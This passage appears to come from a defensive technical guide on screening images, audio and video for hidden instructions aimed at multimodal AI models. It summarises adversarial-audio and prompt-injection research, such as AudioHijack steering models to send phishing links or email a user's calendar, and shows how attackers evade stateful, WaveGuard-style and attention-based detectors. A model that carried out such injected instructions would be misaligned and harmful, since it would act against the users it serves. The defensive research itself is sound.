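*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022) detects repeated uploads of slightly altered copies of the same picture. It first rounds the pixel values coarsely, so that 120 and 126, for example, become the same number. It then cuts the picture into many overlapping runs of pixels, computes a cryptographic hash of each run and keeps a small selection, always chosen by the same rule. A slightly altered copy still contains many identical runs, so some of the selected hashes match. Blacklight flags the upload if there are too many matches.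 It stores the hashes of everyone's uploads, so opening a new account doesn't help the attacker. The researchers found that it usually detected an attack after a handful of attempts.

Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023) showed how to evade this defence in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks*. Their attack uses its first few uploads to find out how similar two pictures can be before the defence rejects one, then makes later uploads just different enough to avoid rejection. Adding this step to existing attacks raised their success rates against Blacklight and similar systems from almost 0% to almost 100% on several image sets, within a reasonable number of attempts.

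The attack depends on seeing the rejections, so a service would probably reveal less by answering normally and reviewing the account afterwards. This delays any action against the account and lets some attempts through. Query matching also does not help against perturbations that an attacker computes entirely on other models, as Cisco's researchers did, because the attacker may submit the finished image only once.

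Near-copies are also common in legitimate use. People ask several questions about the same photograph, and a computer-use agent may send a screenshot after every click, most of them nearly identical. A service for such agents would have to exclude consecutive screenshots from the same session or look for other signs of an attack, such as a series of images where a fine pattern changes across the whole image while the visible content stays the same.

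## Screening audio and video

Audio needs two kinds of check, one for data hidden in the file and one for sounds that steer the model. Transcribing a recording and filtering the text catches ordinary speech that a listener missed. However, current audio models also respond to optimised noise, and the best detector for it becomes less effective once an attacker knows about it. Video screening has to examine the same frames that the model will receive. Researchers have studied hidden content in video much less than in images, so several video checks are based on how software reads the file rather than on measured results.

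### How a recording reaches a model

The samples in a digital recording measure the sound wave at successive instants, and the sampling rate is the number of samples per second. A CD stores 44,100 samples per second for each channel, each a 16-bit number from −32,768 to 32,767. A recording can hold tones only up to half its sampling rate, so resampling to the lower rate a speech model uses removes high tones.

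Most speech models work on a spectrogram, a picture of the sound with time along one side and frequency along the other. Software cuts the recording into short, overlapping windows and measures the energy at each frequency in each window. The common mel spectrogram groups frequencies into bands modeled on human hearing. On the mel scale, the range from 0 to 1,000 hertz takes up 1,000 units, but the range from 7,000 to 8,000 hertz takes up only 138. The spectrogram also discards phase, the position of each wave in its cycle.

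Older voice assistants transcribe speech first and pass the text to a language model, so a text filter can check the transcript. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes newer models that feed the sound directly into the language model. A screen for these models has to make its own transcript.

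### Messages in the last bits of sound

The file checks for images also work here with small changes. A WAV file, the usual uncompressed audio format, consists of labelled blocks much like a PNG, so the screen can list unexpected blocks and leftover data. Schneider points out that attackers can put instructions in an MP3's ID3 tags, the text fields for details such as artist and title, so the screen should run those tags through the text filter.

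LSB hiding is also the most common method for sound. Wendzel, Krätzer and colleagues estimate in *Combining Different Existing Methods for Describing Steganography Hiding Methods* (2025) that about 70% of some 800 audio steganography projects on GitHub use it. A one-minute mono recording at 16,000 samples a second has 960,000 samples and can hide 120,000 bytes in their last bits, about as much as a one-megapixel greyscale picture can hide in the same way.

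Changing the last bit of a 16-bit audio sample moves it by about 0.00003 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.008 for a pixel value. Background noise in an ordinary voice recording usually spans many levels, so the last bit is close to random even before anyone hides a message in it. A model that receives a spectrogram is unlikely to recover the message, because each window blends hundreds of samples. Compression to MP3 or AAC, the main lossy formats, destroys the hidden message, as JPEG compression does in pictures.

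The noise also weakens the pair tests used to detect LSB replacement in pictures. Suppose the most common sample values in the one-minute recording each occur about 480 times, and the count falls by about one for every two steps away from zero. The two counts in each pair are then almost equal even in a clean recording, and each varies by about 22 through chance. The chi-square test therefore can't detect the evening-out of counts that LSB replacement causes.

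Sample pairs analysis does slightly better. In the earlier picture example, 30% of neighbouring values were equal or belonged to the same pair, and a message filling 20% of the pixels produced a gap of 3.8 percentage points between the two shares the test compares. In a noisy recording, only about 2% of neighbours might be equal or in the same pair, so the same message would produce a gap of about 0.25 points, only two and a half times the typical random error of 0.1. This rough calculation fits the summary by Wendzel and colleagues, who say LSB replacement is easy to detect when it uses more than 20% of the possible positions and undetectable for very short messages in long files.

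Messages hidden in the last bits are easier to detect in some recordings. If an editor has doubled the volume, every sample is an even number, so any message stands out. Messages also stand out in digital silence, a run of samples that are all exactly zero.

Trained detectors find smaller messages. The best detector in *Comprehensive Review of Audio Steganalysis Methods* (Ghasemzadeh and Kayvanrad, 2017) measures a recording, overwrites the least significant bits of its samples with random data, and measures it again. The measurements change more for a clean recording than for one that already holds a message. The detector also reverses the mel scale, which is based on human hearing, to give high frequencies the finest resolution, because a competent sender makes changes that people can't hear.

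The reviewers tested it on 4,169 clean recordings and on copies with messages hidden by four programs. After training on the same four programs, it caught about 99% to 99.7% of the copies with hidden messages and flagged 0.7% to 1.3% of the clean recordings. The lowest rate tested was 0.12 bits per sample, about a hundred times the rate of a 142-byte instruction hidden in the one-minute recording.

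Trial extraction is still the best way to find short instructions hidden as plain text. The program has to read whole 16-bit samples, try the channels separately and together, and test several numbers of bits per sample.

### Hiding in MP3 files, echoes and phase

Methods for hiding data in lossy formats change how the encoder compresses a file. An MP3 encoder rounds the sound more and more coarsely until each short stretch fits the available space. MP3Stego continues rounding until the length of the compressed data is odd or even, whichever matches the next bit of the hidden message. This makes some stretches coarser than necessary, and the space saved lets the encoder store the next stretch more finely. Detectors look for these unusual jumps in coarseness between neighbouring stretches.

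RS analysis also works on one method of hiding messages in MP3 files. A program called UnderMP3Cover writes message bits into the last bit of the volume setting for each stretch of audio. Researchers divided these settings into groups of four and ran RS analysis on them as if they were pixels.

Echo hiding encodes bits in audio by adding a faint copy of the sound a few milliseconds later, with one delay for 0 and another for 1. The echo creates a regular ripple in the spectrum. A detector can take the logarithm of the spectrum and apply a second Fourier transform, which turns the ripple into a peak at the echo's delay. Some detectors count how often peaks fall at the same delay, but a sender can defeat them by varying the delays in a secret order, which spreads out the peaks.

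Phase coding hides a message in the phase of each audio segment, because the ear is poor at sensing phase. Detectors look for unusual phase jumps between segments. A model that receives only a spectrogram gets little of the phase information, so the method matters mainly for agents that can open the audio file.

The table gives detection results that Ghasemzadeh and Kayvanrad collected or measured. The MP3Stego messages used 12.5% of the program's capacity, and the ranges cover simple to complex recordings.

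| Hiding method | What the detector measures | Stego files caught | Clean files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase coding | Phase jumps between segments | 98.2% | 5.0% |
| Echo, single copy | Peaks at the echo's delay | 82.2% | 12.2% |
| Echo, paired copies | Peaks at the echo's delays | 94.0% | 10.8% |
| MP3Stego | Jumps in coarseness | 92.2–95.3% | 7.5–12.0% |
| MP3Stego | Patterns in neighbouring coefficients | 91.2–93.2% | 5.5–6.1% |

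The reviewers rank the test for jumps in coarseness first among the MP3Stego detectors. But their accuracy figures for it are only the share of stego files it caught. When false alarms are included, the coefficient test does slightly better at this message size. Either test would raise thousands of false alarms on a service that receives 100,000 recordings a day.

Files from unfamiliar software are even harder to screen, as is the case with pictures. *Calibrated steganalysis of mp3stego in multi-encoder scenario* (2017) reports that the accuracy of earlier detectors fell by as much as 23.2% when the files came from several MP3 encoders. Adding measurements that identify the encoder restored it.

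Most of these detectors also work on only one hiding method. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Spec-ResNet*, instead trained a neural network on spectrograms, reasoning that any change to the compressed data also changes the decoded sound. They filtered out the predictable part of each spectrogram and combined several window lengths. They report better accuracy than earlier detectors on MP3Stego and three AAC hiding methods.

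Senders can optimise against trained detectors too. *FGAS* (2025) describes a method that substantially reduces detectors' accuracy by adjusting the hidden signal according to their responses. *Adversarial Audio* (2019) describes hiding a message as a perturbation that a particular speech recogniser turns into text. A neural detector built to find messages hidden in MP3 files could not detect these perturbations reliably.

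### Sound that a model hears and a person misses

A loud sound masks quieter ones close to it in time and frequency, so a person may hear only music in a recording where a speech model picks out words. The screen should transcribe the recording as the model will receive it, each channel separately, and a copy with the quiet passages amplified. It should also transcribe a mono mix, because mixing stereo down to mono can cancel a sound that was masking another. All the transcripts then go through the filter used for typed input.

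DolphinAttack, a 2017 demonstration cited by Schneider, controlled voice assistants with ultrasonic commands, which are too high-pitched for people to hear. A microphone's circuits distort a strong ultrasonic signal, producing a command at audible frequencies inside the device. The recording therefore contains speech at normal frequencies, and a check for high frequencies finds nothing. Transcription recovers the words but doesn't reveal that nobody in the room heard them. Asking the user to confirm any consequential voice command is a safer defence.

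An uploaded file can contain high tones directly. Proper resampling to 16,000 samples a second first filters out everything above 8,000 hertz. Without that filter, resampling shifts high tones below 8,000 hertz, so a 15,000-hertz tone reappears at 1,000 hertz. Image-scaling attacks use the same effect, called aliasing. The screen should resample the file itself with a proper filter, check the resampled version and send that same version to the model. It can also flag strong energy above the range of speech, although music and wildlife recordings will cause false alarms.

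A loudness profile, which records the sound level over time, helps to find speech that is missing from a transcript. A recording is suspicious if it has long stretches at the level and rhythm of speech but its transcript is empty. Schneider describes an attack on the speech recogniser Whisper in which a 0.64-second sound at the start of a recording made Whisper transcribe nothing in over 97% of cases. The profile also shows sudden changes in background noise, which can mark a section that someone has altered.

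A few researchers have proposed entropy profiles for the same purpose. *A study on audio synchronous steganography detection and distributed guide inference model* (2025) flags a nine-second stretch of one recording because its entropy fell below 0.2, compared with 0.52 to 0.61 in the first four segments. One example is very weak evidence, and a pause or a steady tone would also lower the entropy.

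### Transcribing twice

*WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) uses the idea behind Feature Squeezing to detect optimised noise in audio. It transcribes a recording and a slightly altered copy, then flags the recording if the two transcripts differ too much.

The transcripts of the original and altered audio are compared by character error rate, the smallest number of single-character edits that turns one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. In one attack, the recogniser transcribed the original as "hey google" and the altered copy as "this is no place for you", the words actually spoken. The first text has 10 characters and the second has 24, so at least 14 edits are needed and the error rate is at least 0.58. Changing one letter in a 24-character sentence would give 0.04.

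They tried five alterations. Three are simple: rounding the samples to 6 bits, reducing the sampling rate to 6,000 Hz and then restoring it, and weakening very high and very low frequencies. The other two rebuild the sound from a compact description, either a mel spectrogram or linear predictive coding (LPC), which models speech as a sound source filtered by the vocal tract.

The researchers then attacked their own detector. The attacker knew the alteration and computed noise that produced the chosen phrase with or without it. The table gives the AUC and the average size of the largest change to any sample. Without a detector to evade, the attacker needed changes of only 81 levels.

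| Alteration | AUC, attacker unaware | AUC, attacker aware | Largest change, attacker aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding to 6 bits | 0.99 | 0.11 | 215 |
| Lower sampling rate | 1.00 | 0.31 | 342 |
| Frequency filter | 1.00 | 0.45 | 92 |
| LPC | 1.00 | 0.94 | 500 |
| Mel spectrogram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 500 |

An AUC below 0.5 means that the attacked recordings looked more consistent than the clean ones, so the simple alterations failed completely. The attacker could beat the last two only by raising the changes to more than 2,000 levels. A listener would notice that noise, which was about 15 to 17 decibels quieter than the speech, whereas the background noise in a quiet room is about 31 decibels quieter than someone talking.

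An earlier check, called temporal dependency, used a single recording without altering it. Yang and colleagues transcribed the first part of a recording on its own and compared it with the start of the full transcript, expecting a mismatch if the recording was adversarial. Hussain and colleagues report that a later attack, which computed its noise for several lengths of the first part, fooled this check every time.

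The WaveGuard results come from 100 short recordings and from speech recognisers that are now old, but they still show which alterations are worth trying for a service that transcribes speech before using it. The extra processing time is modest. A second transcription took about 2.5 seconds on an ordinary processor, and rebuilding the sound took less than one.

### Attacks on current audio models

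Several recent attacks target models that respond directly to audio. Dingeto, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial*, hid perturbations in harmless-sounding recordings and made five models produce harmful content 60% to 78% of the time on average. Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, needed only the audio encoder of Qwen2-Audio, an open model, to find a single perturbation that worked across recordings and speakers. Defenders can search for a reusable perturbation as a fixed pattern, at least until the attacker computes another.

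AudioHijack, an attack by Chen and colleagues, is closest to the threat a screen faces. The attacker alters a recording that someone else gives to a model, without knowing what the user will ask. The researchers computed each perturbation against many sample requests and shaped it to resemble room echo. On 13 open models, the average success rate across types of misbehaviour was between 79% and 96%. The misbehaviour included refusing to answer, passing on phishing links and emailing the user's calendar to a stranger.

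The attack needs the model's weights, but it can transfer to related commercial services. Perturbations that had already worked on open models triggered unauthorised tool use 41% to 65% of the time on three voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral. These agents were closely related to the open models, so the result doesn't show that the attack would work on unrelated closed models such as Gemini.

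The researchers call the changes imperceptible, but they measured this with sound-quality formulas, not listeners. They also compared each attacked recording with an echoing copy of the original, so the scores don't measure how noticeable the echo is. Room echo might be a useful warning sign in a supposed studio recording, though it would be common in recordings of real meetings.

A screen can't save time by sampling a long recording, because altering a small part can be enough to mislead a model. On the smallest model, altering 15 seconds of a one-minute clip made the model respond that it heard nothing 97% of the time. In a ten-minute clip, altering 15 seconds worked 58% of the time, and altering 30 seconds, only 5% of the recording, worked 89% of the time.

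Chen and colleagues tried several defences on the open models. Warning the model about attacks in its prompt reduced the attacks' success rate by less than seven percentage points for most kinds of misbehaviour. Asking the model to review its own answer caught 28% of attacks and flagged 4% of clean recordings. Hiding part of the audio and measuring how much the model's predictions changed detected attacks with an AUC between 0.71 and 0.85.

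They also adapted WaveGuard, but all four alterations they tried had an AUC below 0.6. They didn't test rebuilding the sound from a mel spectrogram, which had held up best against the aware attacker. They had to compare the model's predictions instead of transcripts, because these models answer questions rather than just transcribe speech. Running WaveGuard on a separate speech recogniser wouldn't necessarily help, since noise computed for the audio model may not affect the recogniser's transcript before or after the alteration.

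The most successful detector used the model's attention weights, which indicate how strongly each word of the answer draws on each part of the input. The attack shifts attention from the user's request to the audio. A simple classifier trained on this difference caught 93% of attacks, and 98% of the inputs it flagged were attacks.

To evade the detector, the researchers then weakened the attack's pull on attention. The detector's precision fell to 0.90 and its recall to 0.69, while the attack's success rate dropped by no more than ten percentage points. If the test set held equal numbers of clean and attacked recordings, the share of clean recordings wrongly flagged rose from about 2% to 8%. The detector also needs access to the model's internals, which customers of a hosted service don't have.

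Given these results, a service has no dependable way to detect optimised noise in audio. Transcription is still worthwhile because it finds hidden speech, which is much easier for an attacker to make than optimised noise. For agents that accept recordings from strangers, limits on their tools matter more than any audio detector.

### Which video frames a model sees

A video is a series of still pictures, called frames, usually with a soundtrack. Models often receive only a sample of the frames, such as one per second. At that rate, a model would see 600 of the 18,000 frames in a ten-minute clip recorded at 30 frames per second.

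A screen that reads the text in every frame spends most of its time on frames the model never receives. If OCR takes a tenth of a second per frame, checking all 18,000 frames takes 30 minutes, while checking only the 600 the model receives takes one minute. The saving is larger if a vision model reads the frames. Google gives a figure of 70 tokens per frame for its Gemini models, at which 600 frames use 42,000 tokens and 18,000 use 1.26 million.

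A screen can safely save time by checking only some of a video's frames only if it checks the ones the model receives. At 30 frames per second, a viewer may not notice a single inserted frame. If the service always gives the model the first frame of each second, an attacker who knows this can put the inserted frame there. A screen that samples half a second later would miss it every time.

Choosing a random frame from each second reduces the chance of picking a single inserted frame to one in 30. It doesn't help much against repeated insertion, because the model would still receive about 20 inserted frames from the ten-minute clip if every second contained one.

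The safest method is to extract the frames once, check them and send those same frames to the model. Sending them as still images would use 672,000 tokens for 600 frames at Google's default of 1,120 tokens each. Building a new video from the checked frames, at one frame per second, uses fewer tokens if the service samples at the same rate. The developer has to confirm the sampling rate, because providers can change it.

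A screen can also look for inserted frames directly. At an ordinary cut, the picture changes and stays changed. An inserted frame differs from the frames before and after it, while those two match each other. Perceptual hashes make it fast to compare each of the 1,800 sampled frames with its two neighbours. Camera flashes and lightning produce the same pattern, so finding it is a reason to examine the frame, not to block the video.

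Each sampled frame then needs the image checks at the size the model will use. The lower token count makes small print harder for the model to read, but the model may still read large, faint text. The screen should also send the text from all frames to the filter together, as it does for several images in one message. Schneider warns that harmful content can appear late in a clip, after the opening seconds have passed a check.

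Schneider also found that published research on attacks through video was limited, and knew of no major public incident as of early 2026. Measuring detection rates for inserted frames aimed at current models would help defenders more than further tests on still images.

### Soundtracks, subtitles and pictures that disagree

A video file can contain several soundtracks and sets of subtitles. A player normally uses one soundtrack and may show no subtitles, while the software that prepares the file for a model may use a different soundtrack or include subtitles the player doesn't show. The person and the model can then receive different content from the same file.

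The screen should list every track, transcribe each soundtrack and run all the subtitles through the text filter. It can then compare the subtitles with the transcript using character error rate, as WaveGuard does. Subtitles often shorten speech, so the threshold has to allow for moderate differences. For translated subtitles and dubbed soundtracks, the screen needs to compare meaning instead of spelling.

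The picture is harder to compare with the other tracks, because speakers often talk about things that aren't on screen. It is more useful to check whether one track contains an instruction that the others don't. If the soundtrack is a cooking lesson and the subtitles tell an assistant to send an email, the difference matters even if everything else matches. The simplest fix is to remove every track the application doesn't need.

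### Data hidden in video compression

Video codecs, the programs that compress video, avoid storing every frame in full. They divide each frame into blocks and often describe a block as a copy of part of another frame, shifted by an offset called a motion vector. They store the remaining difference between the block and the copy as rounded coefficients, much as JPEG does.

A sender can hide bits in a video by changing a motion vector by the smallest possible step or a coefficient by one. The encoder corrects for the altered vector by storing a slightly different remainder, so the picture looks normal. A detector can decode the frames, test the nearby vectors and check whether the stored one was the best match. But encoders often choose a second-best vector to save space or time, so clean videos also contain many such vectors. Their number depends on the encoder's settings.

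A long video gives the sender many places to hide data. A 1920 × 1080 frame has about 8,160 blocks of 16 × 16 pixels, so the ten-minute clip has up to 147 million block positions. A 142-byte instruction needs about 568 changes, or four per million positions. A general statistical test is unlikely to detect so few changes.

Some programs that hide data leave recognizable byte patterns in the files they produce. *System steganalysis with automatic fingerprint extraction* searched for patterns that appeared in files made by particular programs but not in clean files. One pattern identified every MP4 video in the test that contained data hidden by OpenPuff. The method also worked well on WAV files made by DeepSound after the researchers allowed some bytes to vary. The check is fast and a match is easy to interpret, but it misses files made by a different program or rewritten afterward.

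These payloads matter only when an agent can run code on the original video. A model that receives decoded and resized frames doesn't receive the motion vectors or coefficients. Giving the agent a newly compressed copy is therefore a better use of effort than trying to detect every hiding method.

### Messages in the words themselves

A message can also be hidden in a speaker's choice of words rather than in the audio or video signal. *Steganography Beyond Space-Time with Chain of Multimodal AI* (Chang and Echizen, 2025) describes a system that transcribes a video, has a language model paraphrase the speech, and then produces a new soundtrack in a cloned voice with matching lip movements. To embed the mark, the language model favours words from one half of the vocabulary, which is selected by a secret key.

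A recipient with the key counts the words that come from the selected half. In a 50-word passage, about 25 should come from that half by chance, and fewer than 2 in 100 ordinary passages would contain 33 or more. At the researchers' threshold, the test caught 95% of marked transcripts and wrongly flagged 3% of unmarked ones, all of them paraphrases of a single nine-second speech. Someone without the key doesn't know which words to count, and measuring the samples, the spectrogram or the pixels doesn't help because the recording contains ordinary speech and pictures.

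A simple false claim is more likely to mislead a model when it is spoken in the recording than when it is typed in the question. *Audio Hallucination Attacks* (2026) tested models with recordings in which a speaker mentioned a sound that wasn't there, such as a car horn. Audio Flamingo 3 accepted false claims about random sounds 1.9% of the time when they were typed and 53.4% when they were spoken. When the sounds were chosen to seem plausible, Qwen2.5-Omni accepted 28.3% of typed claims and 94.6% of spoken ones.

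A text filter can catch a spoken instruction in a transcript, but it is unlikely to flag a false remark about a car horn, because the remark looks like normal conversation. An application that relies on what happened in a recording needs to check such remarks against the sound itself, for example with a separate program that recognises car horns.

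## Setting thresholds when hidden content is rare

A screen that catches most payloads can still be useless if nearly all uploads are clean, because even a small false-positive rate produces far more false alarms than correct detections. Standard test scores don't reveal this problem because most tests use about as many files with hidden content as clean ones.

Suppose a service receives a million uploads a day and one in 100,000 carries a payload. A detector that catches 90% of payloads and flags 1% of innocent files finds 9 of the 10 payloads and raises about 10,000 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in 1,000 is real. If a reviewer spends a minute on each alarm, reviewing them takes about 167 hours a day, or the work of about 21 people working eight-hour shifts.

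The share of alarms that are true is

rd / (rd + (1 − r)f)

where r is the share of uploads that carry a payload (the base rate), d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate. Raising d from 90% to 100% adds one true alarm a day and leaves the 10,000 false ones. Cutting f to a tenth removes 9,000 of them. For half the alarms to be true, f has to equal rd / (1 − r), which is about 9 in a million here. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about systems that watch computers for break-ins, and concluded that the false-alarm rate is what limits their performance.

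### Two million auction pictures

In early 2001, American news outlets reported that terrorists were hiding messages in pictures on auction sites. In *Detecting Steganographic Content on the Internet*, Provos and Honeyman (2001) tested this claim on two million JPEGs linked to eBay auctions. Their program, Stegdetect, ran a chi-square test on the JPEG coefficients in the order that each of three popular hiding programs would change them.

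Stegdetect raised no false alarms on about 1,500 photographs from a single digital camera, but it flagged about 17,000 of the eBay pictures, or nearly 1%. Zero false alarms in 1,500 photographs is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.2%, so chance alone doesn't explain the difference. Many of the web pictures were of much lower quality than the camera's, and the test also reacted to drawings and plain backgrounds.

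The researchers then tried to open any hidden messages. Stegdetect had attributed 15,000 of the flagged pictures to a program called JPHide, and a network of 60 computers tried passwords from a dictionary on each one. The search found the passwords of test pictures that the researchers had planted, but no genuine message.

Finding no messages doesn't prove that there were none. Stegdetect missed 15% to 60% of JPHide messages in the camera photographs, and the dictionary attack would have failed against a strong password. Provos and Honeyman cite a study in which nearly 25% of passwords were weak enough to guess. If the test caught 40% of the messages and a quarter of the passwords were guessable, the search would have found only one message in ten. Finding none would then be compatible with up to about 30 messages, or one in 70,000 pictures, so searching two million pictures was not enough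 to rule out the base rate in the example above.

LinuxSecurity's *Investigation of USENET Images for Steganography Detection Techniques* reports that a later search of a million images from USENET, an early network of discussion groups, flagged about 20,000. That is more than twice the eBay rate.

### How common hidden instructions are now

The best recent counts concern text on web pages. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. The phrases matched 20,350 pages, and the researchers reviewed these and confirmed 9,676. That is about 8 real cases and 9 false ones per million pages, so a plain list of phrases came close to the false-positive rate that the example requires. The list would have missed injections worded differently, so the true number is probably higher. The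 confirmed pages were concentrated on 285 of 24.8 million hosts, so an agent that reads only a few sites might meet many of them or none.

Google ran a similar scan and reported an overwhelming number of false positives, many from research papers and articles about prompt injection. Malicious cases in its scans rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026). A rise of that size would turn 10 payloads a day into 13, which is still very few compared with 10,000 false alarms.

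Payloads may be far more common in some channels, such as job applications, where a sender gains directly if a model obeys a hidden prompt. If 1% of the files there carried payloads, the detector in the example would find 9,000 of them per million files and raise 9,900 false alarms, so nearly half its alarms would be correct. A service with that base rate could use a much looser threshold than a general chatbot.

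None of these counts covers instructions inside pictures or recordings. A service that screens them has to assume a base rate, and should check whether its threshold would still make sense if the real rate were ten times higher or lower.

### Why good test scores mislead

The example detector has an accuracy of 94.5% and an F1 of 0.94 on a test set with equal numbers of clean and stego files, but its F1 would be 0.002 on the service's real traffic. Accuracy on real traffic is also a poor guide, because a program that never flags anything would be right 99.999% of the time.

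AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, but it averages over every possible false-positive rate, and a busy service can use only the lowest ones. A detector that caught nothing at false-positive rates below 0.1% and everything at higher rates would have an AUC of 0.999. But a service screening a million clean files a day would have to accept at least 1,000 false alarms a day for that detector to catch any payloads.

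Pevný and Ker showed how misleading the usual scores can be in *Towards dependable steganalysis* (2015). They tested classifiers on 4.06 million clean Flickr photographs and about 407,000 stego ones. They preferred to measure FP-50, the false-positive rate at the threshold that catches half of the stego files. The table applies three of their results to the example service, which receives a million uploads and 10 payloads a day.

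| Classifier | Accuracy with equal numbers of clean and stego files | Payloads caught per day | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.5% | 10 | 9,070 | 0.1% |
| Same type, stricter thresholds | 77.1% | 5.4 | 326 | 1.6% |
| Trained to avoid false alarms | 74.4% | 4.9 | 56 | 8% |

The least accurate classifier is the most useful of the three for a team that has to review every alarm. It is still far from dependable, even though the test was easy. The messages were very long, at half a bit per non-zero coefficient, and Pevný and Ker called the hiding method "lousy".

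A defender choosing a detector should ask for its detection rate at a fixed, low false-positive rate, such as 0.01%, and for the number of innocent files used to measure that false-positive rate. The testers have to set the threshold before running the detector on those files.

### How many innocent files a test needs

If a detector flags none of n innocent files, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 9 in a million therefore takes about 333,000 innocent files with no false alarms. Measuring a rate of 9 in a million to within about a third takes 1.1 million innocent files, which would produce about ten false alarms.

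Published tests are usually much smaller. The ALASKA#2 test set in Sun and colleagues' SADBench had about 1,440 clean pictures. A detector could score perfectly on it and still raise 2,000 false alarms per million uploads.

Small samples also produce bad thresholds. *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing* (2026) tested detectors of watermarks, the hidden marks that identify an image's origin. It set each threshold to allow 1% false positives on only 100 images. On 500 new images, five of the seven methods had average false positive rates between 1.7% and 3.4%. With 100 samples, the top 1% is a single image, so one or two unusual images determine the threshold.

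Very low false-alarm rates are impractical to measure by counting errors on clean images. Levecque, Klein and colleagues point out in *Toward Reliable JPEG Steganalysis (at QF100)* that confirming a rate of one in a billion would take more than 10 billion images. They calculated the threshold from theory instead. In a JPEG saved at the highest quality, the rounding errors left after decoding should follow a known distribution, so a program can calculate how often a clean image would deviate from it by chance.

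The calculated rates were accurate on artificial images but too low on real ones, where neighbouring pixels resemble each other. The researchers corrected the rates by using only the noisier blocks of each image and comparing them with a reference sample from about 100 real photographs. The program could not classify the 3% of images that had too few noisy blocks. It was also far less sensitive than the best detectors without such a guarantee, and the method covers only one quality setting.

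### Calibrating on the service's own traffic

Collections of clean photographs are a poor guide to what a service receives, as the eBay search showed. In *A study on the false positive ratio of Stegdetect*, Khalind, Hernandez-Castro and Aziz (2013) ran a later version of the same program on 40,303 pictures from Google's image search and 25,000 photographs of pets, assuming that almost all were clean. At the default setting, it flagged about 9% of the Google pictures and 13% of the pet photographs. Across all settings, the rates ranged from 1% to 62% for the Google pictures and from 1% to 82% for the pet photographs. Within the pet collection, photographs of cats and dogs gave significantly different results in 20% of comparisons, compared with 0.6% for two batches of Google pictures.

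The defender should collect a large random sample of the service's recent uploads and record every detector's score for each file. The sample will contain a few real payloads, which can distort a very strict threshold. In a million uploads with 10 payloads, a threshold that allows nine alarms might flag only payloads, and would miss any payload that scored slightly lower. Reviewers should examine the few hundred highest-scoring files and remove any real payloads before the defender sets the threshold.

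The next step is to divide the sample by file type and source, for example into camera photographs, screenshots, scans and pictures saved from social networks. Suppose a service receives 900,000 photographs and 100,000 screenshots a day, and one shared threshold flags 9 in a million photographs but 1% of screenshots. Screenshots then produce 1,000 of the 1,008 daily false alarms. A separate threshold for screenshots reduces these false alarms without making the screen less sensitive to photographs.

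Using too many groups leaves too few files in each to check low rates. A group of 5,000 files, for example, is too small to confirm any rate below about 0.06%. It makes sense to split a group only where the scores clearly differ, and to send files from small or unfamiliar groups for cleaning instead of trusting a threshold that nobody can check.

Finally, the defender should test the thresholds on uploads from a later week and monitor the daily number of alarms. A screen that averages 9 true and 9 false alarms a day will usually raise between 10 and 26 in total. If the count jumps to 60, the cause may be an attack or a phone maker's new camera software.

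AI-generated images are a likely cause of such jumps, since some generators add invisible watermarks. *Steganalysis in the Presence of Watermarked Images* (Le, Graf and Franz, 2013) found that a detector classified most pictures with one type of watermark as containing hidden messages, which made it useless. A two-step classifier restored its original performance. The study used older watermarks than today's generators do, so a service should measure the effect on its own detectors.

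### Combining screens

Running the quickest checks first saves most of the computing time. VALD, for example, compares a model's answers only for the few pictures that fail a quick check. Google took the same approach when it scanned the web. SecurityWeek reports that Google searched for known phrases, then used Gemini and human reviewers to remove false positives.

The whole system misses any payload that the quick check misses. If the quick check catches 95% of payloads and the slow check catches 90% of those, the two together catch 85.5%. The quick check therefore needs a loose threshold and must be sensitive to the same payloads as the slow one. For instance, RS analysis shouldn't be used to choose which pictures get trial extraction, because it can't detect the short messages that trial extraction finds.

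Requiring two detectors to agree reduces false alarms, but usually by less than you would expect from multiplying their error rates. If each detector flags 1% of innocent files and their mistakes are unrelated, both will flag about 100 innocent files in a million. But detectors that both measure noise will often wrongly flag the same grainy photographs. If the second detector flags 30% of the innocent files that the first one flags, both will flag 3,000 in a million, 30 times as many.

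Two detectors also catch fewer payloads together when they tend to miss the same ones. Suppose the screen flags a file when either of two detectors does, and each misses 10% of payloads. If their misses are independent, only 1% of payloads get past both. If the second detector misses half of the payloads that the first one misses, 5% get through.

The defender can avoid guessing how much the two detectors' false alarms overlap by setting the second detector's threshold on innocent files that the first has already flagged. It also helps if the second check relies on a different kind of evidence, such as whether trial extraction produces readable text.

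*Finding Incompatible Blocks for Reliable JPEG Steganalysis* (2024) describes an even stronger final check for highest-quality JPEGs. The check searches for a block of pixels that could have compressed to the stored coefficients. If none exists, someone must have changed the coefficients, so the check raises no false alarms as long as it reproduces the compression correctly. The search is so slow that the paper estimated the detection rate by simulation, assuming unlimited computing time.

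A service usually also runs several checks for different payloads, and their false alarms add up. Twenty checks that each flag 0.1% of innocent files can together flag up to 2%, or 20,000 files in a million. The Bonferroni correction, which Levecque and colleagues used to combine 64 tests on each picture, divides the total allowed false-alarm rate by the number of tests. For a total of 0.1%, each of the 20 checks may flag only 0.005% of innocent files. This keeps the total within 0.1% however much the checks overlap, although the limit is stricter than necessary when they overlap a lot.

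### Looking at accounts as well as files

A sender who uploads many files with hidden content is easier to detect than any one of the files. If a detector flags 1% of innocent files and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags five or more of an innocent user's 20 uploads is about one in 750,000. If all 20 files carried hidden content, it would typically flag 18.

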